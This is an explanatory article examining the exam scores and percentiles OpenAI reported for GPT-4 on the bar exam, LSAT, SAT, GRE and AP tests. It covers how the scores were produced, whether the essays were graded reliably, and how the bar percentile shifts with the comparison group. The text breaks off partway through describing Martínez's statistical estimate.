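# Exam percentiles reported for GPT-4 and later AI models, and what they say about human-level performance

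## The exams and the percentiles reported for GPT-4

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The older GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at its launch in late 2022, had scored in the bottom 10%. Both figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which also ranks the two models against people on 25 other exams and contests, most of them tests that American students take in high school or for university admission. OpenAI described the results as "human-level performance" on most of the exams but did not specify what percentile counts as human-level.

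The bar exam figures were in the news within a day. J.D. Capelouto (2023) reported them on the news site Semafor in *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, and added that GPT-4 had not improved on GPT-3.5 in English or in essay writing, which most later accounts left out. By June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was using the same percentiles in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness, as evidence that AI had reached the level of a "smart high-schooler" and would keep improving at the same rate.

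### Who sits these exams

Law graduates take the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) to qualify as lawyers in most US states. The National Conference of Bar Examiners coordinates the exam, which is meant to test what every lawyer should know and be able to do before getting a license, according to its publication *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. The exam lasts two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half of the points come from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions. The written half consists of six essays (the MEE), worth 30% of the total, and two practical tasks (the MPT), worth 20%. In 2025, 41 states and other jurisdictions used the UBE and 46,885 people took it. Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark, and in 2025 the marks ranged from 260 to 270. GPT-4's reported score of 298 would therefore pass in all of them, regardless of its percentile, while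 GPT-3.5's 213 would fail.

This is the older form of the exam, which NCBE plans to give for the last time in February 2028. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) records the first sitting of a redesigned version in July 2026.

The other four families are all academic:

- The LSAT is the admission test for law school, so people take it three years or more before they see a bar exam. It consists of multiple-choice questions on reasoning and reading and requires no knowledge of law.
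- High-school students take the SAT when they apply to US colleges. It has one section on reading and writing and another on math.
- The GRE does the same job for master's and doctoral programs. Its takers are mostly college students and graduates, and it has verbal, quantitative and writing sections.
- Advanced Placement (AP) exams come at the end of college-level courses that some high schools offer in single subjects, from art history to physics. Many colleges give credit for a high mark.

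### Raw scores, scaled scores and percentiles

A *raw score* is the number or share of questions that someone answered correctly, or the marks that a grader gave. Raw scores from different sittings are hard to compare because test-makers write new questions for each sitting, and some sets are harder than others. Test-makers therefore convert the raw score to a *scaled score* on a fixed scale. The LSAT scale runs from 120 to 180, and the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) adjusts the conversion for each version of the test using a statistical procedure called equating. If one version is slightly harder, a candidate needs slightly fewer correct answers to earn a 160, so that a 160 is meant to represent the same performance on every version.

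Few people who have never applied to law school know whether a scaled LSAT score of 163 is good. A *percentile*, or percentile rank, is the percentage of a stated group of test-takers who scored below a given score. A score at the 90th percentile is higher than 90% of the group's scores, which is what "top 10%" means. LSAC's *LSAT Percentile Table* uses this definition, so nobody reaches the 100th percentile. Even a perfect 180 is at 99.85, because the others who scored 180 are not below it.

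A percentile has no meaning until someone specifies the *reference population*, the people whose scores go into the calculation. Suppose 200 people sit an exam, 100 for the first time and 100 who are trying again after failing. If a score of 150 beats 60 of the first-time takers and 90 of the repeaters, it is at the 60th percentile among first-time takers and the 90th among repeaters. In the combined group it is at the 75th, because 150 of the 200 people scored lower.

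In a conversation published by LSAC (2026), a staff member explained that the LSAT percentile tables count tests rather than test-takers, and that they include scores that candidates later canceled. Someone who sits the LSAT three times is counted three times, so a percentile is not exactly the share of people who scored lower.

In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez estimated that a score of 298 is at about the 62nd percentile among first-time bar takers, and that GPT-4's essays are at about the 42nd.

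### The results

The table gives the scores and percentiles OpenAI published for the main exams, including five of the fifteen AP subjects. The GPT-4 figures are for the version that could process images, while GPT-3.5 could process only text.

| Exam and scale | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-3.5 percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 | ~90th | 213 | ~10th |
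| LSAT (120–180) | 163 | ~88th | 149 | ~40th |
| SAT Reading and Writing (200–800) | 710 | ~93rd | 670 | ~87th |
| SAT Math (200–800) | 700 | ~89th | 590 | ~70th |
| GRE Quantitative (130–170) | 163 | ~80th | 147 | ~25th |
| GRE Verbal (130–170) | 169 | ~99th | 154 | ~63rd |
| GRE Writing (0–6) | 4 | ~54th | 4 | ~54th |
| AP Biology (1–5) | 5 | 85th–100th | 4 | 62nd–85th |
| AP Chemistry (1–5) | 4 | 71st–88th | 2 | 22nd–46th |
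| AP Calculus BC (1–5) | 4 | 43rd–59th | 1 | 0–7th |
| AP English Language (1–5) | 2 | 14th–44th | 2 | 14th–44th |
| AP English Literature (1–5) | 2 | 8th–22nd | 2 | 8th–22nd |

The AP rows show percentile ranges, or *score bands*, because AP marks are coarse. About 15% of the students who take AP Biology get a 5, the top mark, so a 5 covers everything from the 85th percentile up. OpenAI's chart of the results plots the bottom of each band, which the company describes as the conservative choice, and for a 5 it probably is. The wide bands also make the English results harder to interpret. A 2 in AP English Language spans 30 percentile points, so GPT-4 could have written noticeably better answers than GPT-3.5 and still received the same mark. "No improvement" here means no improvement large enough to reach the next band. The result is still clearly weak, since even the top of the band is below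 the median student.

Image input accounts for some of the gap between the two models. Without it, GPT-4's GRE Quantitative score falls from 163 (80th percentile) to 157 (62nd), and its LSAT score falls from 163 (88th) to 161 (83rd). Its bar exam score is the same either way because that exam had no images.

The gains in the table are uneven. GPT-4 ranks 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, 36 above it on GRE Verbal, 6 above it on SAT Reading and Writing, and level with it on GRE Writing. This is partly because a model already at the 87th percentile can gain at most 13 points. But the bar result still looks odd. Martínez pointed out that half of the bar exam consists of written answers, and that GPT-4 scored far below the 90th percentile on the other exams with a lot of writing. Legal essays may suit a language model better than literary ones do, or the 90th percentile figure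 may be wrong.

GPT-4's percentiles vary even more on the exams outside the table. It reached the 99th percentile in the semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and fell below the 5th on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its strangest results are on the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two high-school math competitions. OpenAI put it between the 45th and 66th percentiles on the AMC 12, which is for older students. On the easier AMC 10, it placed between the 6th and 12th percentiles with 5 of 25 questions right, the average score for blind guessing among five options. GPT-3.5 did slightly better. A person with a middling result on the harder exam would be unlikely to do that badly on the easier one. Each percentile is correct as a description of rank, but no one student would have this combination of results. OpenAI did warn that the AMC percentiles are rough,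 because the organizers had not yet published that year's score distribution.

### Why use a percentile as a human baseline

Claiming that an AI system performs at a human level requires a measurement of human performance, and most AI benchmarks don't have a good one. Researchers usually have to recruit and test people, which is slow and expensive, so they test few. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in any human baseline and their qualifications. It asks for this because small samples have often made the baselines for machine-learning benchmarks noisy.

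*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, estimates how well untrained and trained people perform on ImageNet. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and the task is to name what is in a picture, with five guesses allowed. To estimate untrained performance, the group's researchers and some of their friends, five people in all, tried the task with no time limit, for as long as they were willing. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. For trained performance, the group used the better of two expert annotators from an earlier study, who had an error rate of 5.1%.

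AI Impacts says its five people were not a random sample. Even a random sample of five would only let us say, with about 94% confidence, that the true median lies between the lowest and highest results, here 74% and 89%. (The interval misses the median only if all five people fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × ½⁵, or about 6%.) The system now known as AlexNet reached 84.7% in 2012, which beat the median of the five but not the best of them, so we can't be confident that it beat the true median.

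An exam percentile avoids nearly all of these problems. According to NCBE, 34,090 people took the bar exam in July 2025 alone, and the score distribution covers all of them, so it has almost no sampling error. The examinees worked under supervision and time limits. They also had strong reasons to do well, since most had spent three years in law school and their careers depended on the result. Because the exam boards have already tested people, a developer who wants to compare a model with tens of thousands of law graduates needs only a set of past questions, a way to grade the answers, and a table of human scores.

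A full distribution is also more useful than a single average because it allows comparison with the median candidate, the top tenth, or any other level. A baseline made from five people can support one rough number at most. The public can understand a result like "top 10%" without the explanation that "298 on the UBE" would need.

The drawback is that the comparison group is whoever registered for the exam, not a sample chosen to represent a wider population. AI Impacts had too few people, but it could have recruited more of the kind it wanted. Researchers who use exam percentiles have a large enough group but can't choose who is in it. Aschenbrenner's chapter in Situational Awareness puts GPT-4 ahead of "the vast majority of high schoolers" on "everything from AP exams to the SAT". As a description of OpenAI's AP percentiles, this is wrong for English and Calculus BC. It might still be true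 of high-school students in general, but the percentiles can't be used to check this, because most of those students never take AP Calculus BC and so aren't in the reference population.

### Crossing points

People who forecast AI progress want to learn from these figures when AI passed people, or when it will. A *crossing point* is the date at which AI systems reach a chosen human level, or the amount of *training compute* (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) at which they do so. AI Impacts estimated that AI passed untrained human performance on ImageNet in 2012 and trained human performance in 2015, after more than 14 years in which image classifiers had been worse than both.

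The interval between two crossing points often matters more than either date. Employers and governments can see the change coming if AI takes decades to get from the level of a mediocre professional to that of the best, but they probably can't do much in time if it takes a year. In a report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson estimated a broader version of this interval, from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that the second kind of system would need 10,000 times as much *effective compute*, a measure that counts better algorithms as additional computing power. His model's median forecast for the interval was three years.

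Exam percentiles seem to offer direct evidence about this kind of speed, since OpenAI ranked two successive models on the same tests. It gave percentiles for 26 exams and contests. If the median test-taker is the human level, GPT-3.5 was already above it on 12 of them, including both halves of the SAT. On six, among them the bar exam, the LSAT and GRE Quantitative, GPT-3.5 was below the median and GPT-4 above it. Neither model had reached the median on four, including the two AP English exams. On the remaining four, one model's percentile range extends both below and above the median, so the result is unclear. The crossing point therefore falls before, between or after these two models, depending on the exam. Aschenbrenner wrote that the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 "often" went from well below the median human to the top of the human range. That fits OpenAI's reported results for the bar exam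 and a handful of others, but not for most of the exams.

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, uses the same percentiles to try to estimate how far AI would pull ahead of the best humans if its development sped up sharply. It assumes that human scores follow a bell curve and converts each percentile into standard deviations, the usual unit of spread around an average. On the LSAT, GPT-4 without images scored at the 83rd percentile, or 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, and GPT-3.5 scored at the 40th, or 0.25 below it, a gap of 1.2. The gaps on the SAT and GRE sections range from about 0.5 to 1.4, and the post settles on roughly 1 overall. It also guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. Together, these figures give about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective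 compute, "with big error bars". Results from later models on programming and math contests pointed to a similar rate, so the estimate does not depend only on the GPT-4 exams, though any error in the percentiles affects it.

GPT-4's training compute is also uncertain, because OpenAI did not disclose it. Aschenbrenner quotes estimates from the research group Epoch AI that run from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a fivefold range. If GPT-4 is used to estimate the compute at which models match human test-takers, that estimate has this uncertainty in addition to any in the exam results.

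Any claim about when AI passed a human level on an exam depends on three steps. The first is to turn a model's answers into an exam score. For the UBE, this means grading 200 multiple-choice answers, six essays and two practical tasks, which gave GPT-4 a score of 298. The second is to convert the score to a percentile using a distribution of human scores, which requires deciding whose scores to include. The third is to treat that percentile as the point where AI passed a human level. This assumes that the people in the distribution represent that level and that a model and a person with the same score are equally able. OpenAI's report covers the first two steps, while the third has mostly been taken by its readers.

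## How a model's answers become an exam score

OpenAI simulated each exam by finding an exam paper, giving GPT-4 the questions, arranging the grading and converting the marks to the exam's own scale. It describes these steps in an appendix to its technical report. OpenAI ran every exam itself except the bar exam, which a group of legal researchers ran for it.

### Putting the questions to the model

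For each exam, OpenAI used either the latest public official past paper or a practice paper from a 2022–2023 study guide. It had two papers for nearly every multiple-choice section. Its researchers adjusted the prompt and other settings on one, then ran GPT-4 once on the other and reported that score. Using separate papers matters because if you keep changing a prompt until the score on a paper goes up, some of the improvement will be specific to that paper. For the USA Biology Olympiad and a medical self-assessment, OpenAI had only one paper each, so it used the settings from AP Biology. It also reran the two AMC papers after discovering a bug that had limited the length of the model's answers.

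The prompt for a multiple-choice question began with several questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the correct letter, a technique called *few-shot prompting*. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question and picked a letter. OpenAI set the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to 0.3, so a second run could have produced some different answers. On some exams, OpenAI's software took the letter straight from the explanation, and on others it asked the model for the letter in a separate step. OpenAI noticed this inconsistency only afterwards and thinks it made little difference.

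OpenAI did less preparation for the written questions. Because grading by experts is slow, it did no tuning and ran each question once, at a temperature of 0.6. For formal essays, the prompt included a GRE essay that had earned the top mark of 6, to keep the model from answering too briefly. The AP questions came from the 2022 exams, and the two GRE essay tasks came from a commercial prep book.

OpenAI hired one or two experienced essay graders per exam for answers where the quality of the writing counts, which were the GRE essays and the AP essays in English, history, government and art history. It graded the other written answers itself, in subjects like calculus and chemistry, following the official rubrics. Grading those answers leaves less room for judgment than grading essays, but OpenAI was still grading its own model.

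In most multiple-choice sections, the version of GPT-4 with vision saw the exam's images, while the text-only version saw a placeholder with a meaningless file name. In the written sections, OpenAI replaced each image or diagram with a description, worded as objectively as it could, and gave both versions the same one. OpenAI had therefore already done part of the graph reading that a student would have to do.

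GPT-4 may also have seen some of the questions during training. To check, OpenAI took three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searched for them in the training data. It then recalculated each score without the questions it had found and reported the lower of the two results. GPT-4 scored 710 on SAT Math with all the questions and 700 without those found, so OpenAI reported 700. On the LSAT, 39% of the questions were found in the training data, but GPT-4 did better on the rest. It scored 169 without the matching questions and 163 on the full exam, so OpenAI reported 163. The check is of little use for essays, because too few questions remain. Both GRE writing tasks and all six essay questions from the two AP English exams were in the training data.

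### From marks to scores

OpenAI published GPT-4's share of marks on each section along with the final scores, so we can see the effect of the conversions. The table gives results for the version with vision, before any correction for questions in the training data.

| Exam | Multiple choice | Written answers | Conversion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative | 33 of 40 | none | formula | 163 |
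| GRE Verbal | 39 of 40 | none | formula | 169 |
| LSAT | 76 of 100 | none | not specified | 163 |
| SAT Math | 51 of 58 | none | published chart | 710 |
| AP Biology | 58 of 60 | 85% | online calculator | 5 |
| AP Calculus BC | 25 of 45 | 50% | online calculator | 4 |
| AP English Language | 24 of 45 | 53% | online calculator | 2 |
| AP English Literature | 40 of 55 | 39% | online calculator | 2 |

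GPT-4 earned about half of the available points in both AP Calculus BC and AP English Language, but this gave it a 4 in calculus and a 2 in English because the number of points needed for a given AP mark differs between subjects. An AP mark is therefore a poor guide to how many questions the model got right. OpenAI took the thresholds for each mark from calculators on a public study site, which relied on the official scoring guidelines for 2019–2020, and applied them to written questions from 2022. Using thresholds for the right year could change a result near a threshold, but presumably not the one for AP Biology, where GPT-4 scored 58 of 60 and 85%.

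For the SAT, OpenAI used an official sample test's conversion chart, which it found on a test-preparation site. The chart is accurate only if the sample test and the test the model took are equally hard, though the error is probably small.

The GRE conversion is more doubtful. OpenAI used what it called the official formula:

GRE score = 130 + 40 × accuracy

GPT-4 answered 82.5% of the quantitative questions correctly, which gives a score of 130 + 40 × 0.825 = 163. Since the practice paper had 40 questions, the formula adds one point to 130 for each correct answer.

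ETS, which runs the GRE, does not score it this way. *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* explains that ETS converts the number of correct answers to a scaled score by equating, as LSAC does for the LSAT. The computer also chooses the second section of each measure based on how well the candidate did on the first. In *Using GRE® General Test Scores for Business School Admissions Decisions*, ETS tells admissions staff that the final score reflects both the number of correct answers and the difficulty of the questions. Two candidates with 33 correct answers can therefore get different scores, and no formula based on accuracy alone can reproduce them. The formula is right at the ends of the scale, where no correct answers gives 130 and a perfect paper gives 170, but the scores it gives in between are guesses that could be too high or too low.

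According to OpenAI, a GRE quantitative score of 161 is at the 75th percentile, 163 is at the 80th and 165 is at the 85th, so a two-point error in the conversion would move GPT-4 by about five percentile points. The test is also short enough to cause an error of similar size. If we treat its 40 questions as a random draw from all the questions ETS might ask, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.825 × 0.175 / 40), or about 6 percentage points, which is 2.4 points on the GRE scale. Human scores have this kind of error too, but a human distribution averages over thousands of people, while GPT-4's result comes from a single run on one test.

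### The bar exam study

The bar exam team came from the legal technology company Casetext and from CodeX, a legal informatics center at Stanford. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a March 2023 preprint by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, describes how the team gave a preliminary version of GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. A journal version with the same title followed in April 2024, with the same scores and some changes to the account of the grading. At the team's request, OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions and found none.

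For the multiple-choice half, the MBE, they bought a full-length practice exam that NCBE had assembled from official past questions. They asked GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices, and software graded the answers. They ran each combination of prompt and settings three times and averaged the results. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right. The national average for human test-takers is about 68%, and an early version of ChatGPT got 49.2%.

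This prompt included no solved questions, unlike OpenAI's prompts for multiple-choice questions on the other exams. The MBE result in OpenAI's table therefore comes from less favorable conditions than the LSAT or SAT results.

The written half used the real questions from July 2022. The essays were on evidence, contracts, corporations, trusts, civil procedure and real property. The two practical tasks required legal memos, one about a marriage that involved the laws of two states and the other about criminal law and legal ethics. Candidates get a file of documents for these tasks and must rely on the law it contains.

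Each essay question consists of a page of facts followed by three or four sub-questions, and candidates have 30 minutes to answer them all. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 the facts with one sub-question at a time, slightly reworded into a complete sentence. They had tried several formats and found that both GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave more detailed answers this way. They also split up the practical tasks, dividing the first into four separate runs. Human candidates can also work through sub-questions in order, so this isn't a huge advantage. But GPT-4 didn't have to divide its effort among them, which is part of what makes a timed essay hard. The paper doesn't report a score for the questions as printed, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

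A tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, both co-authors of the paper, graded the answers on a six-point scale, where most jurisdictions treat a 4 as passing. They compared each answer with "representative good answers", real candidates' answers that state bars publish as examples. GPT-4's marks on the six essays ranged from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence and averaged 4.2, while ChatGPT's averaged 3.0. In the evidence essay, one sub-question depended on a rule with four requirements for expert testimony. GPT-4 covered all four, but ChatGPT left one out and discussed an irrelevant rule. GPT-4 scored 4.2 and 4.1 on the practical tasks.

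The parts add up as follows:

| Part | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MBE), out of 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays (MEE), out of 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Practical tasks (MPT), out of 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total, out of 400 | 297 | 213 |

OpenAI's figure of 298 is a point higher because it uses the result from the best prompt on the MBE, while the 297 uses the average over all prompts. Picking the best of several results overstates performance slightly, but one point is trivial.

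### Martínez's rerun of the multiple-choice half

In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez checked GPT-4's score as well as its percentiles. For the MBE, he bought the official questions and followed the published procedure with some additions. He tried five temperatures instead of three, with both of the original prompts, and ran each of the ten combinations five times. Over the 50 runs, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. Neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference, and all ten combinations averaged between 75.0% and 76.6%.

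To get a scaled score, he multiplied the number of correct answers by 190/200 and looked up the result in a conversion chart based on NCBE data. He confirmed the MBE score of 158 that goes into OpenAI's total.

Because the two original prompts were quite similar, Martínez then tried two that differed more. The minimal prompt contained only the words "Please answer the following question", the question and its answer choices. The tailored prompt started from the best-performing settings and added several sample MBE questions with answers and explanations, much as OpenAI did for its other exams. He ran each prompt five times at the same temperature.

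| Prompt | Accuracy | Scaled MBE score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 70.9% | about 150 |
| Original study | 75.7% | 157 |
| Tailored | 79.5% | about 164 |

The prompt can therefore change the same model's score on the same exam by 14 scaled points. With the written half held at 140, GPT-4's total would range from about 290 to 304. It's hard to say which prompt gives the fairest comparison with people. Human candidates know what exam they are taking and have usually worked through hundreds of practice questions, which is an argument for the tailored prompt. If the tailored prompt is fairer, the published MBE score is slightly too low.

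Fifty runs make the average very precise for this set of questions, but they don't measure how GPT-4 would do on a different set. By the same rough calculation as for the GRE, a score of 75.7% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or around 5 points on the MBE scale, which is still precise by the standards of these exams.

### Grading the essays

The written half of the bar exam score is much less reliable. Martínez objected that the grading departed from official practice in three ways, and he doubted that real bar examiners would have given GPT-4 the same marks.

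The graders had no official rubric. NCBE gives bar examiners a point sheet for each question, listing the issues and analysis an answer should contain. Katz and colleagues had only the representative good answers from Maryland. The Maryland examiners describe these as successful answers by people who passed, neither average nor necessarily perfect, and it is unclear what marks they received. A grader can judge that GPT-4's essay is slightly worse than one of these answers, but can't turn that judgment into a score without knowing whether the Maryland answer earned, say, a 4 or a 6.

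The two authors, though legal experts, also lacked the standardized training that official bar exam graders receive in applying the scale.

Martínez's remaining objection concerned blinding and calibration. Before the real grading begins, examiners in a jurisdiction mark a set of 30 essays of varying quality without knowing who wrote them. They rank the essays, assign scores, and check that they agree on what earns a 5. Katz and colleagues had no such set, and the two authors knew they were grading an AI model.

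Katz and colleagues partly answered this in the preprint, where they wrote that they had sent "blinded samples" of the answers to peers, who independently gave marks as high as theirs or higher. This makes it unlikely that they were simply grading GPT-4 leniently. But the outside lawyers don't seem to have had the rubric or the calibration essays either, so all the graders could have had the same mistaken idea of what a 4 is. In the journal version, which cites Martínez's paper, Katz and colleagues call the samples "selected" and no longer describe them as blinded. They also say that they could not replicate NCBE's grading process, and that they debated each score and tried to be somewhat conservative. They put all of GPT-4's answers online and encourage readers to judge for themselves.

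There is a further problem with the step from marks to points. The figures in the study match a simple proportion: 4.2/6 × 120 = 84, and 4.2/6 × 80 = 56. Bar examiners do something else. As Martínez notes in estimating his percentiles, they scale the written half to the MBE, so that the two halves have about the same average and spread. In its simplest form the conversion is:

scaled essay score = M + S × (r − m) / s

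Here r is the candidate's average essay mark, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all candidates' essay marks, and M and S are the mean and standard deviation of their MBE scores. The scaled score depends on the other candidates' results, which the proportional method leaves out.

Suppose MBE scores have a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 15. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) If the candidates' essay marks average 4.2, GPT-4's 4.2 is average and is scaled to 140. If their marks average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, GPT-4 is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 155. If they average 4.55 with the same standard deviation, it gets 132.5.

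The proportional method gives a reasonable result for a 4, which is conventionally a passing answer. A candidate with a 4 on every answer would get 133 out of 200, and doubling that gives 266, which is within the range of actual pass marks. Above or below that level, the method could give scores that are too high or too low, and we can't tell which without knowing how human candidates did on the same questions.

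Martínez is also suspicious because GPT-4 had weak results on other exams with a lot of writing. This reason is less convincing, since a bar essay mostly tests whether the writer knows the rules and applies them correctly. Accuracy on the multiple-choice half, which tests similar knowledge and has no grading problem, rose from 49% to 76% with GPT-4, so a large improvement in the essays is about what one would expect.

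### GRE essays under professional graders

To settle doubts about essay grades, an exam's own graders can mark a model's essays without knowing where they came from. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) did this for the GRE in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*. Four of the five researchers work at ETS. The team chose two official essay tasks at random, one on whether governments should fund research with unclear consequences and one on whether studying a society's major cities is the way to understand it. Ten language models each wrote 100 essays on each task. Professional GRE raters, unaware that AI had written any of the essays, scored them on the usual scale of 0 to 6.

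GPT-4's 200 essays averaged 4.53. About half got a 4, nearly as many got a 5, a few got a 6, and none scored below 4. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.42 and the newer GPT-4o 4.67.

OpenAI's contractors had given GPT-4 a 4, based on just two essays. If about half of GPT-4's essays deserve a 4, that score is unsurprising and, if anything, slightly low. Zhong and colleagues used only the issue task, while OpenAI also included an argument task, and they asked for about 500 words but didn't show the model a sample essay. Still, the professional raters also found almost no difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the lack of improvement in OpenAI's table wasn't just due to careless grading or a coarse scale.

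Zhong and colleagues also ran the essays through e-rater, the automated scoring program that ETS uses alongside human raters. It gave GPT-4 an average of 5.01, about half a point more than the human raters did. In their view, e-rater overrates AI essays because ETS built it on human essays, in which good grammar and word choice usually go along with good thinking. AI essays have almost flawless language but rather shallow content. A lawyer grading without a point sheet might make the same mistake, although the human GRE raters mostly avoided it.

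None of this checks the marking of the AP essays. The essays had a large effect on the English Literature result, since GPT-4 got 73% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 39% of the marks for its three essays. OpenAI's contractors didn't mark every exam harshly, as they gave GPT-4 95% of the written marks in AP US History. The English Literature mark may well be correct, but it depends heavily on how one or two people judged three essays.

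### Which scores to trust

The MBE score is the most reliable. It comes from official questions, scoring it requires no human judgment, and a second researcher has reproduced it. The LSAT and SAT scores also come from multiple-choice questions, but each is based on a single run, and the score conversions are borrowed or undocumented. They are probably right to within a few points on the LSAT and a few tens of points on the SAT. I trust the GRE Quantitative score less because its formula is wrong in principle. The GRE Writing score now has more support than OpenAI's two essays alone could provide. The scores for AP English and the written half of the bar exam are the least reliable.

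The uncertainty in the essay scores hardly affects whether GPT-4 passed the bar exam. With 158 on the MBE, it needed only 112 on the written half to reach 270, the highest pass mark in use in 2025. The proportional method converts 112 to an average of about 3.4 out of 6, so the pass would be wrong only if the graders had overrated its answers by more than 0.8 of a mark on average. Martínez accepts that the essay scores would have to be wildly inaccurate to overturn the pass. GPT-4's percentile is much more sensitive to scoring errors. He calculates that if the written score were nine points lower, only about a quarter of a mark per answer, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th.

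## How the bar exam percentile depends on the comparison group

If GPT-4's score of 298 is accurate, it beats about 90% of people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019, about 68% of those who took it in July 2018, and an estimated 62% of first-time takers nationwide. Among first-time takers who passed, it beats about 45%. OpenAI reported the 90% figure without specifying the comparison group.

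### Where the 90th percentile came from

NCBE does not release percentiles for the UBE, and nearly all states publish only pass rates, since passing is what matters for getting a license. OpenAI must have taken its percentile from somewhere else, but its technical report doesn't cite a source for it. In an appendix, the company explains how it got percentiles for the SAT, GRE, AP and AMC exams, attributes the others to "official score distributions", and lists references. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez checked those references and found nothing about the UBE.

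The other lead is a footnote in the March 2023 preprint by Katz and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 the exam. They wrote that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile, and ChatGPT's would fall below the 10th, on a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration" that readers could find online. They didn't name the chart. The rest of the preprint compares GPT-4 with the average test-taker and with the states' pass marks, and gives no percentile for the total score.

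The chart almost certainly came from Illinois. Until the state adopted the UBE in July 2019, its bar examiners published tables that converted scores on the Illinois exam into percentiles, and test-prep companies passed them on to UBE candidates elsewhere. JD Advising's *UBE Percentiles* recommends the 2018 chart as the best approximation it could find, and says the numbers "do not change drastically between administrations". They do seem stable from one July to the next, but they change drastically between July and February.

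On the February 2019 chart, a score of 290 is at the 85th percentile and 300 is at the 90th, so 298 is at about the 89th, which fits the footnote. On the July 2018 chart, 298 is at about the 68th. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) also identifies the February 2019 exam as the researchers' benchmark.

OpenAI rounded "approaching the 90th percentile" to "~90th" in its table and "the top 10%" in its announcement. This rounding is harmless, but the GPT-3.5 figure is further off. On the February chart, GPT-3.5's total of 213 is at about the 2nd percentile. The footnote correctly describes this as "below the 10th", but OpenAI reported it as about the 10th. OpenAI may have read the footnote loosely, or the number may describe only the multiple-choice half, where GPT-3.5 was at about the 10th percentile of February takers.

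Other accounts were no more specific. Karen Sloan reported for Reuters in March 2023 that GPT-4 was in the 90th percentile "of actual test takers". Illinois Tech, where Katz teaches, announced the paper by Katz and colleagues by saying that GPT-4 had scored 75% on the bar exam, placing it in the 90th percentile. But 75% is GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice half, and the 90th percentile is for the total score. Bucerius Law School, a German school with which Katz is also affiliated, gave the same 75% but ranked it in the "top 15%" in *openai and bucerius center collaborate on gpt 4 evaluation paper*. That ranking fits GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 158, which is at the 86th percentile on the July chart, though this may be a coincidence.

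### Why February takers score lower

Most law students graduate in the spring and take the bar exam in July. Those who fail can try again in February, so the February group is smaller and contains far more repeaters. According to *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* in NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner, 45,274 people took the multiple-choice half of the exam in July 2018 and 21,316 took it in February 2019.

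In Illinois, 60% of the people who took the exam in February 2021 (426 of 710) were repeaters, while repeaters make up about 23% of July takers nationally. Repeaters also do much worse than first-time takers. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers. The overall pass rate was 43%, which implies that about 70% of the candidates were repeaters (0.3 × 62 + 0.7 × 35 ≈ 43). The overall pass rate in July was 68%.

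The Illinois charts show the same gap in scores, with a median of about 264 in February and 282 in July. Illinois now requires 266 to pass, according to UIC Law's *Overview of Illinois Bar Exam*, so the median February candidate would miss the current pass mark by about 2 points, while the median July candidate would clear it by about 16.

This gap comes mainly from weaker candidates in February, though harder questions or stricter grading might explain some of it. NCBE equates scores on the MBE, the multiple-choice half of the exam, so a 140 is meant to represent the same performance in either month. *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), a tutor's blog post, puts a 140 at the 49th percentile in July 2018 and the 73rd in February 2019. An earlier post on the same blog, *MBE Percentiles (July 2017)* (2017), puts it at the 47th percentile in July 2017 and the 69th in February 2017, and describes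 the figures as nationwide. The same performance therefore ranks more than 20 percentile points higher against February's candidates.

High scores are also rarer in February. In the national distributions that The Bar Examiner published, about 13% of July takers scored in the MBE bands from 165 up, compared with about 4% of February takers.

### Martínez's calculation

The July chart is a fairer comparison, but it still includes repeaters, who score about 16 points below first-time takers on the MBE, and it counts them again each time they retake the exam. To compare GPT-4 with first-time takers only, Martínez had to estimate the distribution of their scores, because nobody publishes it. He assumed the scores follow a *normal distribution*, or bell curve, which is fully determined by its mean and standard deviation.

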